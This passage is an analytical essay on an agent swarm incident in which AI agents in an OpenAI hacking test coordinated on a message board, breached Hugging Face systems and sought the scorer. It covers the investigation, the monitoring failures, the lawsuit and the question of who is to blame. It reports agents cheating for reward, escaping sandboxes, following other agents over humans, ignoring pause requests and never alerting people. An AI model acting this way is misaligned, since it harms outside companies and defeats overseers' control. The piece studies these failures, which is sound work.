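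To check this, they had software classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
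| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

When the software had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts to about 30. These motives are hard to separate, since an agent might read earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them.

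The agents had misunderstood how the test was scored. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents that already had it gained nothing from days of further work. This makes it hard to say that the test's scoring caused the attack. The cause was a scoring rule that the agents had inferred from a published paper, and OpenAI could not have found that rule by inspecting its own scoring program.

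These findings depend on software that the investigators did not fully trust. The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues sorted them with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to inspect the classification of motives closely. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, nothing it removed mattered to their conclusions.

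When Wijk and colleagues write that an agent believed or wanted something, they are relying on the text it produced while reasoning and on what it did next. In the sample of transcripts they checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned that its own task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack, and continued. These transcripts contradict Fortune's July account that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task.

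### Work, rules and handovers

The board began with a request for help from an agent that had an impossible task. When a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it run longer, the first gave it a file of everything it had learned. The second agent became the main organizer and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

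The agents also made rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. In one case, a file that several agents needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how an earlier agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the agent, and left the new file in place.

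That is a small version of the test the windmill passed, since one part dropped out and another took over its work. The agents also came to need something like Callon's rules about who may speak for whom. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

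The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Others overwrote files they had been asked to leave alone. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI concludes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and quotes an agent complaining that another group had ignored its requests to pause.

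No army or company would meet a standard of perfect coherence. Still, agents on the board together achieved things that the investigators thought even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Each agent was shut down as soon as it submitted its answers, for example, so none could see how the scorer treated its answers. Agents on the board persuaded others that were about to finish to leave behind a program that would report on the scorer after they were shut down, even though those agents could not benefit from the report.

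### Dissent

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that recognized it as hacking and decided to stay out. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent kept using its illegitimate access but avoided anything that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

An agent once used the board to ask the others for consent or a veto before sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It worried that the email would be manipulating a real person. Another agent vetoed it, and the first one complied. The agent that objected was one of those that had started the attack on Hugging Face, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's computers.

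But dissent was rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack joined in. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task, another noted that there was no user to notify, and some treated the board as the authority to report to.

Agents could also drop their doubts under pressure. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, though no person had approved anything. Wijk and colleagues report one researcher's possible explanation, that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate with other agents in certain settings. An agent that had learned to take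 instructions from agents it worked with may also have taken them from one it didn't know.

The few refusals still matter for deciding what acted. Agents with the same weights, reading the same board, decided differently, so the weights did not determine what each one would do. A single transcript, whether or not it showed a refusal, would therefore have been poor evidence of what the model tended to do.

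### Which unit had the goal?

OpenAI's staff ran the test, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, to measure what their models could do. OpenAI had no goal of attacking Hugging Face, and the staff's aim does not explain why the agents went where they did.

Each agent's assigned goal was to solve its own task. The agents that joined the board had instead come to seek a passing score by any route, a goal that was misaligned in the sense that their instructions forbade it. Nearly all the agents that the investigators classified were interested in the scorer, so one could conclude that the board's goal was just the goal of most of its members, which is how Quinton thought of groups in general.

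The agents that gave up their own chances are harder to fit into this view. One agent had a very large budget left and had to decide whether to end its run early for the sake of an experiment. It reasoned that this would give the team information but end its own chance, which was perhaps already close to zero. Others told it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed. A second agent promised to take a similar risk, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it had already spoiled its own score and that the result could save hundreds of others. It wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that continuity and fairness were in favour, and it appears to have gone ahead.

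These agents mostly thought they would fail anyway, so they gave up little by making the sacrifices. But an agent whose only goal is its own score has no reason to help others, even when it would lose little by helping. At this point, the project on the board was guiding agents even though it could no longer help them with their own tasks. The collective pursued this goal through the agents, although they could state it and some argued about it, unlike the three reviewers whose votes a script combined.

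A goal that belongs to a composite also has to survive disturbance and the replacement of parts. The evidence on this is mixed. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, and nobody took over the coordinators' role on the same scale. This doesn't prove that the attack depended on them, since it had also produced nothing useful about the scorer. The main organizer of the scorer project had already lost interest after the agents it sent to look found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to attack.

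Given that loss of interest, Hugging Face seems to have been a means rather than an end by Kenton and colleagues' test. When they lost access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one politely told the board that its credentials no longer worked. By 13 July, agents were again working on OpenAI's own systems.

The weights are a different kind of unit. They contained no plan to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI found that some of the habits behind the attack had become more common during the training of the internal research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. In a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and unintended tools. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this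 behavior. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high score.

So the agents shared a goal, the board extended the goal's reach and sometimes led agents to put it ahead of their own scores, and training had made the methods familiar. The claim about the board is the least certain of the three because it rests on a few days of activity and on software-written summaries that may have exaggerated the coordination.

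### "The model did it" and "the set-up failed"

OpenAI gives both explanations. It lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also says that it had not applied its public products' safeguards to this test. In later experiments, which OpenAI describes as preliminary, the prompt and harness that customers get could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

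Writers outside the company mostly chose one explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes OpenAI the subject of its opening sentence, which describes the company missing the warnings and failing to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives both explanations within a few lines. It points to gaps in monitoring and governance, but its summary of what happened describes agents that "autonomously coordinated".

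Part of the difference comes from who investigated what. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement did not cover safeguards, the company's response, or how training had produced the behaviour. As a result, the independent evidence is mostly about what the agents did, while the account of the company's actions, including those of people who could have stopped the agents, came mainly from OpenAI.

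OpenAI's account is still quite damaging to the company. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The monitoring system that reads models' reasoning was not running on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

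Similar incidents have raised the same question at other companies. According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the worst, asking what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. This framing is sensible because an answer would have to cover both the agents and their circumstances.

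The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the complaint said that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. The Hugging Face breach, which involved 700 agents, is one of these incidents, and so is a case in which a single agent allegedly got out of its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK notes that the total does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

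### Who answers for it

California is suing OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. It wants an injunction, an order to remove the nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that relays NBC News, adds that prosecutors accuse OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an unsafe environment and ignoring warning signs. The case therefore depends on the agents having acted outside their makers' control, and on this being the makers' fault. The state can argue this without deciding whether the swarm was itself an agent.

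In his discussion of the citizen and the gun, Latour concludes that all the actants involved in an action must share responsibility for it. Here those would include the weights, the organizer of the board, the impossible tasks, the paper that the agents misapplied, the staff on call, and the managers who let the test resume. This is a good list of what contributed, since removing almost any item might have changed the outcome.

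The list is much less useful for deciding who must answer for the breach. A paper cannot pay a penalty, and an agent whose run has ended cannot change its conduct. Dividing responsibility evenly among the items would reduce the company's share every time someone added one, even though the company chose most of them. The company also had the power to cancel the test, which writing the paper gave no one.

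The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame can also go wrong in highly automated systems, when the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In hindsight, the advice on 27 June that the test could go on was a mistake, and whoever gave it is the obvious person to blame. But OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board a week later, so the person on call probably had no clear rule for recognizing it. Disciplining that person would not have given the next one any better guidance.

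Blame can also move in the opposite direction from the one Elish describes. When people say that a rogue AI did it, the machine gets the blame, which protects the organization behind it. This protection lasts only until someone asks who was running the machine, as journalists did almost at once in the Hugging Face case.

### Two errors and what they cost

Descriptions of the breach are also guides to what needs fixing. OpenAI's repairs, or the ones it has announced, apply to several different units.

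| Unit | What went wrong | What OpenAI did or plans |
|---|---|---|
| The single agent | It kept trying when its task was impossible | Training that rewards stopping safely or asking for clarification |
| The group | Agents accepted instructions from strangers | Training to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| The model | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating | Locked away the weights and stopped work on the model and its derivatives |
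| The sandbox | Agents could reach shared services and, through them, the internet | Stronger isolation, with several independent barriers |
| Monitoring | Nothing was reading the agents' reasoning during the test | Monitoring of all tool-using training and tests for models at Sol's level or above |
| The organization | Early warnings did not lead anyone to stop the test | Clearer rules on who can stop a run, and a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm in the most severe cases |

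Someone who sees only "the rogue AI" mistakes a network for a single actor and tries to fix the problem by removing the model. OpenAI removed the model, with good reason. But a company that did only that would still have had a test with 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, no monitoring of the agents taking it, and responders without clear authority to stop the test.

The next model would have entered the same set-up, and in a sense it already had. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the shared service. The first model's weights could not explain everything these agents did, since some of the means and know-how were in storage where any agent could find them.

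If the complaint about the September incident is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring detected the escaped agent within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Replacing the model would not have shortened that delay, so repairs have to address the specific part of the system that failed.

False dispersion is the opposite error. An observer finds many small faults in the parts of the network and fixes them without noticing that all the instances share a tendency. OpenAI seems to have done something like this in early July. After heavy activity by agents caused an outage of the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI's security team found an intrusion and treated it as one. The team blocked the routes the agents had used, cancelled their credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed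 on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages for one another, and a new board was growing.

Each repair was reasonable for a service with a security problem, but none changed the agents' readiness to set up a board. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model trained while the first one existed. This is as close as the incident comes to a controlled test, because the engineers blocked one route and the behaviour came back by another while the model and the impossible tasks stayed the same.

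Reading transcripts one at a time hides this kind of tendency. In May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it if they found it. The agent did no harm, and a reviewer could easily have dismissed the note as an oddity. OpenAI saw the pattern only when it compared a large number of runs and looked at how serious the communication was as well as how often it happened, because the overall frequency hardly changed.

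The hundredfold improvement from OpenAI's production harness needs similar care. Suppose one agent in ten would attack shared systems under the test conditions, and only one in a thousand with the better harness. In a test with 10,000 agents, about ten would still attack. If agents work alone, the harm falls a hundredfold. But it took only one agent to start the message board, and more than 50 others had joined within a few hours. A per-agent rate is a poor guide to the behavior of a group in which one agent's discovery becomes available to all the rest, though a better harness should also make the others less willing to join.

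Running different models in the same set-up would help to show how much of the problem lies in the weights. The two models' shares of the attack, about 95% and 5%, don't settle it, because a model that OpenAI launched more often or ran for longer would have more agents in the attack even if both were equally inclined to join. Wijk and colleagues could not question the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution against another breach, but it prevented the most direct comparison.
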